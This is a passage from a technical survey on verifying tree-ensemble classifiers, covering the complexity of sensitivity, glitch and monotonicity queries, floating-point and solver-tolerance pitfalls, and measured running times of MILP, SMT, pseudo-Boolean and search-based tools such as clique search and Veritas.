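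Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With small numbers, an algorithm can list all the totals reached so far and extend the list one number at a time. The same method decides single-feature sensitivity for trees of depth 1 if their leaf values are whole numbers of moderate size, as in the pseudo-Boolean encoding. For 100 trees with leaf values between −1 and 1, multiplied by a precision factor of 1,000 and rounded, every total lies between −100,000 and 100,000, so the list has at most 200,001 entries. Rounding does not make the problem easier in this way at depth 3, because Kantchelian and colleagues' construction already uses only small whole numbers.

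### Glitches and monotonicity

Chandra and colleagues use 3-SAT again for glitches and add a control feature r. For each of the m clauses, they build a subtree of depth 3 that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if not. They put a copy of this subtree in each of two trees, one that uses it only when r is at most −0.5 and another that uses it only when r is above 0.5 − ε, for a small positive ε. For r in between, both trees output 0. As r increases, the score goes from the number of true clauses to 0 and then back to that number.

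The outer inputs are more than 1 − ε apart, so if at most m − 1 clauses are true, the magnitude is below (m − 1)/(1 − ε), which is less than m when ε is below 1/m. If all the clauses are true, the magnitude can exceed m. For example, with three clauses and ε = 0.1, the magnitude is below 2.23 if two clauses are true and can reach almost 3.33 if all three are. Finding a glitch with a magnitude above m is therefore as hard as solving the formula. The extra split on r makes the trees 4 levels deep.

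Checking monotonicity of the raw score is also NP-hard at depth 4, which can be shown by adding a control feature r to Kantchelian and colleagues' model. Each tree uses its clause when r is 0 and outputs 0 when r is 1. Raising r from 0 to 1 then lowers the score exactly when the score was positive, which requires a solution to the formula.

At depth 1, a query's hardness depends on whether it concerns scores or classes. Each tree tests only one feature, so the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.

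| Search in trees of depth 1 | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An input with a positive score | easy | Each feature can take its best value independently |
| A drop in the score as one feature rises | easy | All other features cancel out of the difference |
| A change from class 1 to class 0 as one feature rises | NP-hard | The other features must bring the score close to 0 |
| A glitch in the score | easy | All other features cancel out of both differences |
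| A glitch that changes the class twice | NP-hard | The other features must bring the score close to 0 |

The third row follows from swapping the two leaves of the fourth tree in the subset-sum example, because raising s then lowers the class exactly when the selected numbers add up to 9. The last row follows from giving s three intervals, with outputs of −8.5, −9.5 and −8.5.

### Few trees or few features

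Chen and colleagues also give an exact algorithm for local robustness that combines the trees one at a time. It finds every overlapping pair of leaves from the first two trees, treats each pair's shared box as a leaf of a new tree, then combines that tree with the third, and so on. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, they bound the running time by a constant times the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed.

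Ahmad and colleagues write that sensitivity is easy if both the number of trees and their depth are fixed, but NP-hard if only the number of trees is fixed. The hardness claim conflicts with their remark that a single tree of any depth is easy. K trees with at most n leaves each have at most n^K combinations of leaves, and so at most n^(2K) pairs of combinations, which is polynomial in n for any fixed K. The claim makes sense only if one measures a tree's size by its depth D instead of its number of leaves, which can be as large as 2^D.

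A polynomial running time can still be impractical, since 100 trees would give an exponent of 100. Having few features helps more, but even the earthquake model, which has only four, can have about 10¹¹ cells.

Varshney and colleagues found another easy case: trees of depth 1 when only a few features must stay the same. For each feature that may vary, their algorithm finds the lowest and highest total from the trees that split on it. Adding up the lows and the highs gives the range that the varying features can contribute. The algorithm then tries every combination of intervals for the fixed features and checks whether the varying features can push the score to either side of 0. Two fixed features with 20 thresholds each have 21 × 21 = 441 combinations. But most sensitivity queries let one feature vary and fix all the others, so this case rarely applies.

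### Ensembles trained to be easy to verify

Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles that are easy to verify, instead of looking for a faster algorithm for every ensemble. If an attacker can change each feature by at most k, an ensemble is "large-spread" when any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree may be closer.

Each feature can vary over a range of width 2k, which can then contain thresholds from only one tree. Changes that affect different trees therefore involve different features and never conflict. In the two-tree example, the thresholds on x are 1 apart, so the model is large-spread for k below 0.5. For such k, adding the most extreme reachable leaves gives the exact answer. The earlier example, where this method gave 4 instead of 1.5, had k = 0.6.

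The 2023 paper covers forests that classify by majority vote. For each tree, its algorithm finds the smallest change to the input that makes the tree vote for the wrong class. It then sorts these changes by size and combines the smallest ones until a majority of the trees vote for the wrong class, which takes 51 changes for 101 trees. If the combined change is larger than k, the forest is robust at that input. The algorithm works for all the distances in the paper and takes time proportional to N + m log m for N nodes and m trees.

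In boosted ensembles, a small change to the input may barely move the score while a large one moves it a lot. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) shows that L∞ robustness still takes only linear time, because each feature can change by up to k regardless of the others, so the attacker can choose the best leaf in every tree. With L0, L1 or L2, all the changes share one budget, and the problem stays NP-hard. The proof again uses subset sum. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, three trees have thresholds at 3, 5 and 6 on separate features, and crossing a threshold adds that number to the score. All features start at 0.25, and the attacker needs a score of 9 with an L1 budget of 9. Crossing 3 and 6 uses just over 8.5 of the budget and adds 9 to the score. Crossing 5 and 6 would use more than 10.5, which exceeds the budget. Calzavara and colleagues solve such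 problems with a table of whole-number budgets, which is fast when the budget is small.

The large-spread condition doesn't make sensitivity easy. No two trees in Varshney and colleagues' subset-sum model share a feature, so the model is large-spread for every k, but single-feature sensitivity is NP-hard.

### The cost in accuracy

Ordinary training rarely produces large-spread ensembles. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained for the 2023 paper, every pair of trees violated the condition, because many trees used the same thresholds on important features. Their training algorithm therefore selects trees with few conflicts and shifts the remaining thresholds apart. The table gives the accuracy of forests with 101 trees of depth 6, for the largest k tested on each dataset.

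| Task | k | Ordinary forest | Large-spread forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Boosted models lost less accuracy. The 2024 training algorithm builds trees in sequence and prevents each new tree from using thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. On the two image tasks and web spam, accuracy did not fall for L∞ and fell by at most 0.03 for L0 and L1. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosted models lose less because each tree is trained to compensate for the weaknesses of the previous ones.

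All of these datasets have at least 254 features, and the condition is much more restrictive when there are fewer features. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and k is 0.015, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 trees can use that feature. With four such features, an ensemble of 100 trees could use at most 1.36 features per tree on average.

### What NP-hardness implies

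Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method that works for every ensemble, but particular ensembles can still be easy. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the models produced by common training methods may be easy. Their hard examples are ensembles that encode logic formulas, and ordinary training data would be unlikely to produce such ensembles.

NP-hardness also does not prove that the worst case takes exponential time. Until October 2026, researchers could derive such a bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Kantchelian and colleagues' translation uses one feature per variable, so the hypothesis would have implied that finding a positive score takes time exponential in the number of features. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis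 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so this argument no longer works.

The refutation does not make verification faster in practice. OpenAI published a separate refutation, and Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula.

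## Rounding, strict inequalities and other gaps between formula and deployed model

A solver's answer applies to the formula, and the deployed software may behave differently. The solver can return a false counterexample if the formula allows behaviour that the software never shows, but running the software once exposes the error. If the formula omits some of the software's behaviour, the solver can prove a property that the software violates, and the mistake can't be detected from the result.

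### Thresholds and sums in 32 bits

XGBoost works with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, while an SMT solver uses exact arithmetic. The 32-bit number closest to 0.42 is about 0.419999987. An input of 0.41999999 is below 0.42, so a formula with the threshold 0.42 sends it left. In XGBoost, the input and the threshold round to the same number, so the "less than" test fails and the input goes right. Kumar therefore converts all thresholds and inputs to 32 bits.

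The property also has to refer to inputs after conversion to 32 bits. In the two-tree example, the thresholds 2, 3 and 5 are exact in 32 bits, and the formula satisfies the claim that every input with x below 2 gets class 1. But 1.99999999 rounds to 2, so 32-bit software gives the input (1.99999999, 4) a score of −1.5 and class 0. The claim does hold for every 32-bit value of x below 2, because the proof covers all real values of x below 2.

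Floating-point software also rounds after every addition, so a sum depends on the precision and on the order of the terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, gives an example: 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 would give 1 in both. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani made VoTE add up the trees' outputs in 32 bits and then divide by the number of trees, to match scikit-learn and CatBoost. They note that other libraries may use 64 bits or divide each tree's output before adding.

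Different programs can compute different sums from the same saved model. *TreeWalker* (2026) describes a program that runs trained ensembles and adds XGBoost's 32-bit leaf values in 64 bits. On all 117,096 inputs in the comparison, the program's raw scores were closer to the correctly rounded sum than XGBoost's were. By default, the program also reorders the trees, which changes the order of the additions.

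These errors are small. When software adds n numbers one after another in 32 bits, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 100 trees with leaf values between −0.5 and 0.5, that is 99 × 0.00000006 × 50, or about 0.0003. A proof that the exact score is at least 0.0003 therefore guarantees class 1 in the 32-bit software too, but a proof that it is at least 0 does not.

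The tree-by-tree proof of monotonicity needs no allowance for rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if every tree gives the higher input at least as large a value, and both sums add the trees in the same order, every rounded partial sum is also at least as large for the higher input. If some trees' values fall and others rise to compensate, rounding can turn an exact tie between the sums into a tiny drop.

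### Base scores, missing values, categories and votes

Kumar warns that XGBoost keeps the base score outside the list of exported trees. Suppose the two-tree model has a base score of −1.2. Inputs with x of at least 3 and y below 5 then score −0.2 instead of 1, so they get class 0. A solver given a formula built from the trees alone would still "prove" that every input with x below 2 or at least 3 gets class 1. This error does not affect queries about differences between scores, because the base score cancels.

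Missing values are a larger gap. XGBoost gives each split a default direction for inputs that lack the feature. The encodings of Kumar, Ahmad and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues contain only numeric comparisons, so their proofs cover only inputs with no missing values.

A missing value can follow a combination of branches that no number can. Suppose tree 1 sends a missing x left at x < 2, and tree 2 sends it right at x < 3. For y below 5, the trees then return 1 and 3, for a score of 4, while the highest score for any numeric x is 1.5.

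To cover the case where x is missing, one can replace each split on x with its default branch and verify the smaller model separately. If k features may be missing, there are 2^k patterns of missing features. For large k, it is better to give each of these features a binary variable that records whether it is missing and have the solver search over the patterns.

Khouna and colleagues turn the 11 features of a census dataset into 41 columns by giving each category its own 0-or-1 column. Unless the formula requires exactly one column per group to be 1, a solver could return a person with two occupations. But if the deployed software encodes an unfamiliar category as all zeros, this rule excludes that input, so a proof does not cover it. Some libraries split directly on sets of categories, and a parser that reads such a split as a numeric comparison produces the wrong formula.

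Libraries also differ in how they treat a value exactly equal to a threshold. Khouna and colleagues' encoding includes the upper edge of each interval for random forests but the lower edge for XGBoost. Under the random-forest rule, the point (2, 4) in the two-tree example would score 1.5 instead of −1.5. The difference matters most for whole-number features, whose values can equal thresholds.

For random forests, the formula must also combine the trees' outputs as the software does, by averaging or by majority vote. Suppose three trees give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.57, so scikit-learn, which averages, predicts class 1, but a majority vote would pick class 0 by two to one. A robustness proof for one rule therefore does not apply to a forest that uses the other.

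### Strict inequalities

Several conditions in these queries are strict, such as x < 2 or f < 0. An SMT solver represents them exactly. The simplex procedure of Dutertre and de Moura replaces x < 2 with x ≤ 2 − δ, where δ stands for an arbitrarily small positive number. The procedure gives δ a value only after finding a solution.

Gurobi rejects strict inequalities with an error message because an optimum may not exist (there is no largest number below 2) and because the solver works with tolerances, so it can't distinguish x < 2 from x ≤ 2. The user has to choose a margin and write, for example, x ≤ 2 − 0.001. *Strict inequalities*, a help page for the optimisation toolbox YALMIP, adds that an extremely small margin would have no effect because of the solver's tolerances.

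The glitch in the two-tree example shows what each choice does. Its magnitude approaches 2.5 but never reaches it. The lowest of the glitch's three inputs, x⁻, must be below 2, and the highest must be at least 3.

| Condition on x⁻ | Result of the search for the largest magnitude |
|---|---|
| x⁻ < 2 | No maximum, but a glitch above every α below 2.5 |
| x⁻ ≤ 2 | 2.5, at x⁻ = 2, where the real model has no glitch |
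| x⁻ ≤ 2 − 0.001 | 2.4975 |

With the margin, a search for a glitch above 2.499 finds none, even though x⁻ = 1.9999 gives one of 2.49975. Software with 32-bit inputs does have a largest glitch, of about 2.4999997, because the largest 32-bit number below 2 is about 1.99999988.

A margin on the score can hide a violation in the same way. If the lowest score in a region is −0.0005 and the program requires f ≤ −0.001, the program has no solution even though the region contains an input with class 0. It is safer to use f ≤ 0 when trying to prove a property and f ≤ −0.001 when looking for counterexamples. If only the program with f ≤ 0 has a solution, the two results neither prove nor refute the property.

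Replacing a strict inequality with a non-strict one and a margin sometimes excludes no valid solutions. All scores in the two-tree example are multiples of 0.5, so f < 0 is equivalent to f ≤ −0.5. Similarly, in pseudo-Boolean constraints, a whole-number sum below 12 is at most 11.

### Solver tolerances and large constants

According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts a constraint violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one. It can therefore report a solution to the contradictory constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰. When feasibility depends on differences this small, turning presolve on or off can change whether the solver reports the problem as feasible.

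Large constants magnify the tolerance on whole numbers. In the sign test from the MILP section, z = 1 is supposed to guarantee a score of at least 0 through the constraint f ≥ −M(1 − z). But the solver also accepts z = 0.99999 as 1, and the constraint then requires only f ≥ −0.00001M:

| M | Lowest score that can pass as class 1 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.00004 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | −10 |

With M = 1,000,000, the point (2.5, 4) can count as class 1 even though it scores −1.5. When even the smallest valid M is large, Gurobi suggests giving the solver the rule "if y = 0, then x = 0" directly, which may be more accurate but often takes longer. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* also describes a setting for this problem.

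Even an encoding without large constants is slightly inexact. If a threshold variable is 0.00001 instead of 0, the leaves on the wrong side of the split can receive that much weight. For 100 trees of depth 5 whose leaf values differ by at most 1, this could shift the score by up to 100 × 5 × 0.00001 = 0.005 in the worst case, so a violation found with a margin of 0.001 may not be real.

Wrongly reporting that no solution exists is more dangerous than reporting a false counterexample. Gurobi gives an example of how this can happen, using a linear program with 975 constraints that the solver normally finishes in 0.03 seconds. Multiplying or dividing its columns by random factors of up to 10⁸ gives a mathematically equivalent problem, but the solver reported it as "infeasible or unbounded". The manual advises keeping all coefficients within six orders of magnitude. The coefficients in the tree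 constraints are all 1 or −1, so only the leaf values, the feature ranges and M can widen this range.

### The rounding theorem

The pseudo-Boolean encoding deliberately rounds after multiplying by the precision factor α, and Ahmad and colleagues prove a bound on the effect. For the first input, which needs a score of at least δ, the encoding rounds the scaled leaf values up and the required total αδ down. For the second input, it rounds in the opposite directions. The rounding only loosens the conditions, so every pair of inputs that satisfies the exact conditions remains a solution. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no such pair exists.

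A reported pair may fall short of the required scores. With m trees, rounding up adds less than 1 for each of the m leaves that the input reaches, and rounding the total down removes less than 1. After division by α, the first input's score satisfies

f ≥ δ − (m + 1)/α

and the second input's score is at most −δ + (m + 1)/α.

The main experiments use a probability gap of 0.15, which makes δ 0.619. For an ensemble of 100 trees, α is 1,000 and the possible shortfall is 101/1,000 = 0.101. The first input is therefore guaranteed only a score of at least 0.518, which is a probability of 62.7% instead of 65%. The second input's probability can be as high as 37.3% instead of 35%. The class still changes, but this is not guaranteed for requested gaps below about 0.025, because δ is then smaller than the shortfall.

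Such a shortfall can occur with just two trees, for which α is 20 and the rounded total must be at least 12. Two leaves with value 0.251 each scale to 5.02 and round up to 6, so their rounded total is 12, even though their true sum is 0.502, well below 0.619.

Raising α reduces the shortfall. Ahmad and colleagues prove that for any model, some α is large enough to make every counterexample exact. The model has finitely many possible scores, so there is a gap between δ and the highest score below it. Once (m + 1)/α is smaller than that gap, no counterexample can score below δ. To keep the shortfall below 0.001 for 100 trees, α must exceed 101,000.

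### Replaying counterexamples and checking proofs

Running every counterexample on the deployed model, as Kumar did, catches all the false ones, whatever their cause. The tool of Ahmad and colleagues returns the pair of inputs, so a user can check whether the pair reaches the full gap. VoTE computes its outputs with the same arithmetic as the library, which makes a mismatch less likely.

A replay should use the whole deployed pipeline, including any software that prepares the inputs. If the query allows it, the values should come from the middle of their intervals, such as x = 2.5 between 2 and 3, so that rounding can't push them across a threshold. Otherwise the user needs every digit of each value. Kumar prints one counterexample with groundwater at 5.000 metres, but the specification covers only depths above 5 metres, so the printed value falls outside it. If a replay doesn't reproduce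 the violation, the property is still undecided, and the user can exclude that cell and search again.

A proof needs two checks, one of the translation and one of the solver's reasoning. To check the translation, one can fix the formula's inputs to known values and compare its score with the model's. Kumar did this for the explainable boosting machines on 20 test samples, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹². Such a test would expose a missing base score, but it could easily miss an error that affects only rare inputs.

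For the reasoning, some solvers write down their steps in a form that a small, separate program can check:

- **SAT:** CaDiCaL, which Khouna and colleagues use for one of their encodings, can write proofs in the standard DRAT format.
- **Pseudo-Boolean:** RoundingSat can write proofs for the checker VeriPB.
- **SMT:** cvc5 can produce checkable proofs for linear real arithmetic.
- **MILP:** an exact version of the solver SCIP can write certificates for the checker VIPR.

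Gurobi offers no equivalent. According to its documentation, there is no simple way to check that a mixed-integer solution is optimal, and the company can't provide a mathematical proof of optimality.

Users of Gurobi can at least repeat the query with an unrelated solver. In experiments by Chandra and colleagues, Gurobi and Z3 both finished every single-feature query on four small models and found glitches in the same number of features for each model, 18 of 32 in total. This agreement makes a numerical error in Gurobi unlikely on those models, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in the conditions given to both solvers.

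## Measured running times of MILP, SMT and specialised algorithms

Gurobi and Z3 both finished on the four small glitch-search models, so their results agreed. Z3 finished no queries on ten of the other eleven models. Other comparisons also show small differences in running time on small models and very large ones on large models, so the average speed-up depends heavily on which models a study includes.

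### Gurobi against Z3 on glitches

Chandra and colleagues gave each solver up to 5,000 seconds per feature to find a glitch with a magnitude above 0.001. The table shows the average time per feature, excluding queries that timed out, for eight of their 15 models.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | Gurobi | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, robust | 20 | 4 | 8 | 0.2 s | 28.9 s |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 5 | 8 | 0.78 s | 1,149 s |
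| Breast cancer, 22 features | 60 | 3 | 22 | 0.98 s | 718 s (1 timeout) |
| IJCNN, ordinary | 60 | 8 | 22 | 4.5 s | all timed out |
| Bankruptcy | 200 | 5 | 16 | 39 s | all timed out |
| Web spam, robust | 100 | 8 | 76 | 716 s (1 timeout) | all timed out |
| Two-class digits, ordinary | 1,000 | 4 | 357 | 216 s (2 timeouts) | all timed out |
| Two-class digits, robust | 1,000 | 5 | 369 | 2,195 s (21 timeouts) | all timed out |

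On the ordinary diabetes model, Gurobi was almost 1,500 times as fast as Z3. The paper does not state the hardware or the number of processor cores. By default, Gurobi uses several cores and Z3 uses one. This may have widened the gap but could hardly explain a factor of 1,500.

The experiment changed both the solver and the encoding, so it doesn't show that Z3 itself is that much slower. Z3 received a formula in real arithmetic. A pseudo-Boolean version of the glitch query might have suited it better, but Chandra and colleagues did not test one.

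Their results also show that running time depends heavily on how the query is posed. For the robust web-spam model, checking all 76 features separately took about 16 hours. A single query that let Gurobi choose the feature found a glitch in 252 seconds, because the solver only had to succeed on one feature. On the robust digit model, however, the single query timed out, although Gurobi found glitches in 254 features when it checked them one at a time.

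Searching for the largest glitch took much longer than searching for any glitch. On the ordinary diabetes model, it took 540 seconds instead of 0.57. On the 22-feature breast-cancer model, Gurobi found a glitch in 2.8 seconds but did not finish searching for the largest one within 5,000 seconds. The printed objective contains a product of two variables, which may account for part of this difference.

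### SMT against pseudo-Boolean constraints on sensitivity

Ahmad and colleagues compared two encodings of feature sensitivity, using Z3 for both. They used a machine with 20 cores at 1.3 GHz and 64 GB of memory, set a limit of one hour per query and required a probability gap of 0.15. They implemented the SMT encoding themselves, based on an earlier method. The times are averages over single features.

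| Model | Trees | Depth | Pseudo-Boolean | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 4 | 6 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Diabetes, robust | 20 | 5 | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s |
| Cod-RNA, ordinary | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s |
| Two-class digits, robust | 50 | 6 | 14.9 s | timed out |
| IJCNN, robust | 60 | 8 | 331 s | timed out |
| Higgs, ordinary | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | timed out |

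The equal times in the first row are probably mostly program startup and model loading, since four small trees require very little solving. The encodings' running times differ clearly only from the ordinary diabetes model onwards.

Running times varied widely between features, which the averages do not show. On the IJCNN model, one feature took 16 seconds and at least one other exceeded the one-hour limit. On the Higgs model, the fastest query took 130 seconds and the slowest timed out. The paper does not explain how its averages account for timeouts.

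The required gap also strongly affects running time. In a separate test on the IJCNN model, the solver took 16 to 17 seconds for gaps of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, but 1,100 seconds for 0.4 and 923 seconds for 0.45. One likely reason is that few or no pairs of inputs change the class by such a wide margin. So a tool that is fast at a gap of 0.15 may be slow for a user who only cares about confident reversals.

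By contrast, greater precision added little running time. When Ahmad and colleagues raised the precision factor α from 100 to 1,000,000 on the same model, the time stayed between 15.7 and 22.4 seconds. At the highest setting, rounding can reduce a score by at most 61/1,000,000, so there is little reason to accept the much larger error of the default setting.

### How the MILP overtook the pseudo-Boolean encoding

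On glitches, Gurobi was much faster than solving a general SMT formula. Varshney and colleagues state that a MILP based directly on the 2016 encoding is slower than the pseudo-Boolean encoding. These results are compatible because they compare MILP with different methods, and the pseudo-Boolean encoding is also faster than the general SMT formula.

Varshney and colleagues cite the 2025 sensitivity paper for their statement, but Ahmad and colleagues left the 2016 encoding out of that paper's timings because Veritas had already outperformed it on local robustness. The evidence comes from Varshney and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which they ran three programs on 1,290 single-feature queries. Each run had one processor core and a 3,600-second limit, and both MILPs used Gurobi.

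| Program | Average speed-up of the new MILP over it | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 MILP with two copies | about 8 times | 153 |
| Pseudo-Boolean encoding | about 5 times | 205 |
| New MILP | – | 0 |

The pseudo-Boolean encoding is faster on average than the plain MILP but finishes fewer queries. The improved MILP is faster on average than both and finishes the most queries. Its additional constraints and objective help the solver rule out false differences between the two inputs.

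No model in the experiments had both 800 trees and a depth of 8, although the abstract describes models with "up to 800 trees of depth 8". The 800-tree models had an average depth of 4 or 5, and the only models of depth 8 had 60 trees. A full tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves, compared with 32 at depth 5.

On 538 queries about models with more than two classes, the new MILP was about 15 times as fast as the plain one. The new MILP finished all of them, while the plain MILP timed out on 256. The next table gives average times for four of the models, each with 100 trees. These averages count every timeout as 7,200 seconds, twice the time limit.

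| Model | New MILP | Plain MILP |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, robust | 119 s | 5,668 s |
| Handwritten digits, robust | 109 s | 3,344 s |
| Red wine | 3.83 s | 3.89 s |
| Iris flowers | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |

The improvements made no practical difference on the two small models. On the image models, the study tested only the 100 of 784 pixels that the trees use most often.

Varshney and colleagues also let two to five features vary at once, and the queries became faster. A plausible reason is that freer inputs allow more counterexamples, and the solver can stop at the first one. They instead attribute the speedup to a smaller search space, because fewer features must stay the same. This is less plausible, because each feature that may vary needs separate threshold variables for the two inputs, so the program has more independent variables.

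### Building leaf combinations without a general solver

Some methods avoid general solvers by restricting the problem. Large-spread ensembles need special training, and the tree-by-tree check works only for properties such as monotonicity. VoTE, clique search and Veritas work on ordinary ensembles. All three combine leaves from different trees and discard a combination as soon as the boxes of its leaves do not overlap.

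VoTE, the enumeration tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, produces boxes of inputs that each have a known output. Because the output is a fixed number within each box, VoTE can check nonlinear conditions, which a MILP or a linear SMT formula cannot express. It can also list every region that violates the property. However, the number of combinations limits VoTE to small ensembles.

Chen and colleagues' clique search represents the ensemble as a graph. Each leaf that an allowed input can reach is a point, and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. A clique with one leaf from every tree is a possible leaf combination, because if every two boxes overlap, all of them share a common region.

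Finding the best such clique is as hard as the original problem, so the algorithm approaches it in stages:

1. Divide the trees into small groups, for example of two or four.
2. In each group, list all combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap, and treat each combination as a single new leaf.
3. Add up the highest value in each group. The total is an upper bound on the raw score.
4. Stop there, or merge the groups into larger ones and repeat.

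In the two-tree example, when each feature of (2.5, 4) may change by up to 0.6, the bound before merging is 1 + 3 = 4. Merging removes the combination of 1 and 3, leaving totals of 1.5, −1.5 and 1, so the bound falls to 1.5, which is the true maximum.

In a large ensemble, the algorithm usually stops long before all the trees are in one group. For a robustly trained model with 300 trees, Chen and colleagues merged the trees only once, into 75 groups of four. The bound doesn't account for conflicts between trees in different groups, so it may be too high but is never too low, and a bound below 0 still proves robustness. Repeating the check for ten radii gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

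### Clique search against MILP

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on Intel Xeon Platinum 8160 processors. The table shows average times per input for ordinary boosted models with two classes. The last column compares r*, the exact radius from the MILP, with the radius that clique search proved safe.

| Model | Trees | Depth | MILP | Clique search | Proved radius / r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
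| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 0.86 |
| Web spam | 100 | 8 | 47 s | 0.40 s | 0.66 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 4 | 23 s | 0.59 s | 0.81 |
| Higgs | 300 | 8 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 0.79 |

On the Higgs model, clique search was 3,163 times as fast as the MILP and proved robustness out to 79% of the exact radius. The MILP averages for this model come from 50 inputs instead of 500 because the runs took so long. Without its whole-number requirement, the MILP took 50 minutes and proved robustness out to only about an eighth of the exact radius.

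However, the MILP solver found r* and an input at that distance that changes the class, whereas clique search returned only a bound. The comparison also doesn't show what bound the MILP solver would have reached if Chen and colleagues had stopped it after a second or two.

Users often need only a bound. For a robustly trained digit classifier with 200 trees, clique search proved that 78% of the test images keep their correct class when every pixel changes by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the MILP. But if the proved radius is slightly below the required one, the bound does not show whether the classifier is robust at the required radius.

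Chen and colleagues also tested a tighter bound that accounts for overlaps between neighbouring groups. For handwritten 2s and 6s, it raised the average proved radius from 0.046 to 0.050 (r* is 0.057) and took 2.4 seconds. On the Higgs model, it raised the radius only from 0.0022 to 0.0023, and the time rose from 1.3 to 22 seconds.

### Veritas and its two bounds

Devos and colleagues criticise clique search for taking steps that are too large. With 100 trees and groups of two, seven rounds of merging would give the exact answer, but each round can be exponentially harder than the one before, so the algorithm stalls after a few rounds. It also merges groups even when this doesn't improve the bound, and it produces an example only if it runs to the end.

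Veritas builds combinations of leaves one leaf at a time. It scores each partial combination by adding the leaf values chosen so far to the highest value still possible in each remaining tree, and always extends the combination with the highest score. This is the A* algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, adapted to find a maximum.

Suppose Veritas looks for the highest score in the two-tree model when y is below 5:

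| Leaves chosen | Value so far | Best possible remainder | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| 1 in tree 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −2 in tree 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in tree 1, 0.5 in tree 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

After choosing a leaf in tree 1, Veritas extends the combination whose estimate is 1.5. The extended combination is complete and scores 1.5. No other estimate is higher, so 1.5 is the maximum, and Veritas never has to extend the combination that starts with −2.

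The estimates never fall below the true value, so the highest one on the list is an upper bound on the maximum whenever the search stops. To find complete combinations early, Veritas multiplies the estimated remainder by a factor ε between 0 and 1, which favours combinations that are nearly complete. Every complete combination gives a real input, whose score is a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas then raises ε step by step, reusing its earlier work. It is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it can provide bounds whenever it is stopped.

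Devos and colleagues state that the maximum is at most the score Veritas finds divided by ε. This holds if all leaf values are at least 0, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose there are two options, one with leaf values of −10 in the first tree and 20 in the second, the other with 1 and 0. With ε = 0.5, the first option has an estimate of −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0 and the second an estimate of 1. Veritas returns the second, with a score of 1, so the formula gives a maximum of at most 2, although the true maximum is 10. Adding a constant to each tree's leaf values to make them non-negative, then subtracting the sum of these constants from the resulting bound, restores the guarantee.

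### Where Veritas is slow

Devos and colleagues report that Veritas is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. It also did well in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, which confined each feature to an interval, but it did badly on sensitivity, where two inputs can lie anywhere.

Ahmad and colleagues compared Veritas with their pseudo-Boolean tool. On the ordinary diabetes model, Veritas took 198 seconds and the pseudo-Boolean tool took 5.9. On the cod-RNA model, the times were 346 and 8.3 seconds. Veritas found no pair of inputs for the digit or Higgs models within an hour, and it ran out of memory on the IJCNN model after about 15 minutes.

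These times overstate the difference, because Veritas had to find the largest possible change in the output, while the other tool only had to find a change of a fixed size. Ahmad and colleagues therefore also stopped Veritas after the time their own tool had needed. The best pair Veritas had found by then was at least as good as their tool's for 56% of the features on the ordinary diabetes model and for none on the cod-RNA model. This comparison still favoured Veritas in one respect, because a large change counted in full even when both outputs belonged to the same class.

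Varshney and colleagues adapted Veritas to more than two classes and ran it with a limit of 1,200 seconds per query. Veritas found no usable gap on their six largest models, matched the new MILP on the red-wine model, and found a gap 2% as large as the MILP's on the iris model.

The contrast probably arises because the estimates are more accurate near a given input. There, most trees have only a few reachable leaves, so the highest remaining value is close to what the ensemble can achieve. When both inputs are free, almost every leaf is reachable at the start, so the estimates are far too optimistic and Veritas has to keep a huge number of partial combinations in memory.

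### How time grows with trees and depth

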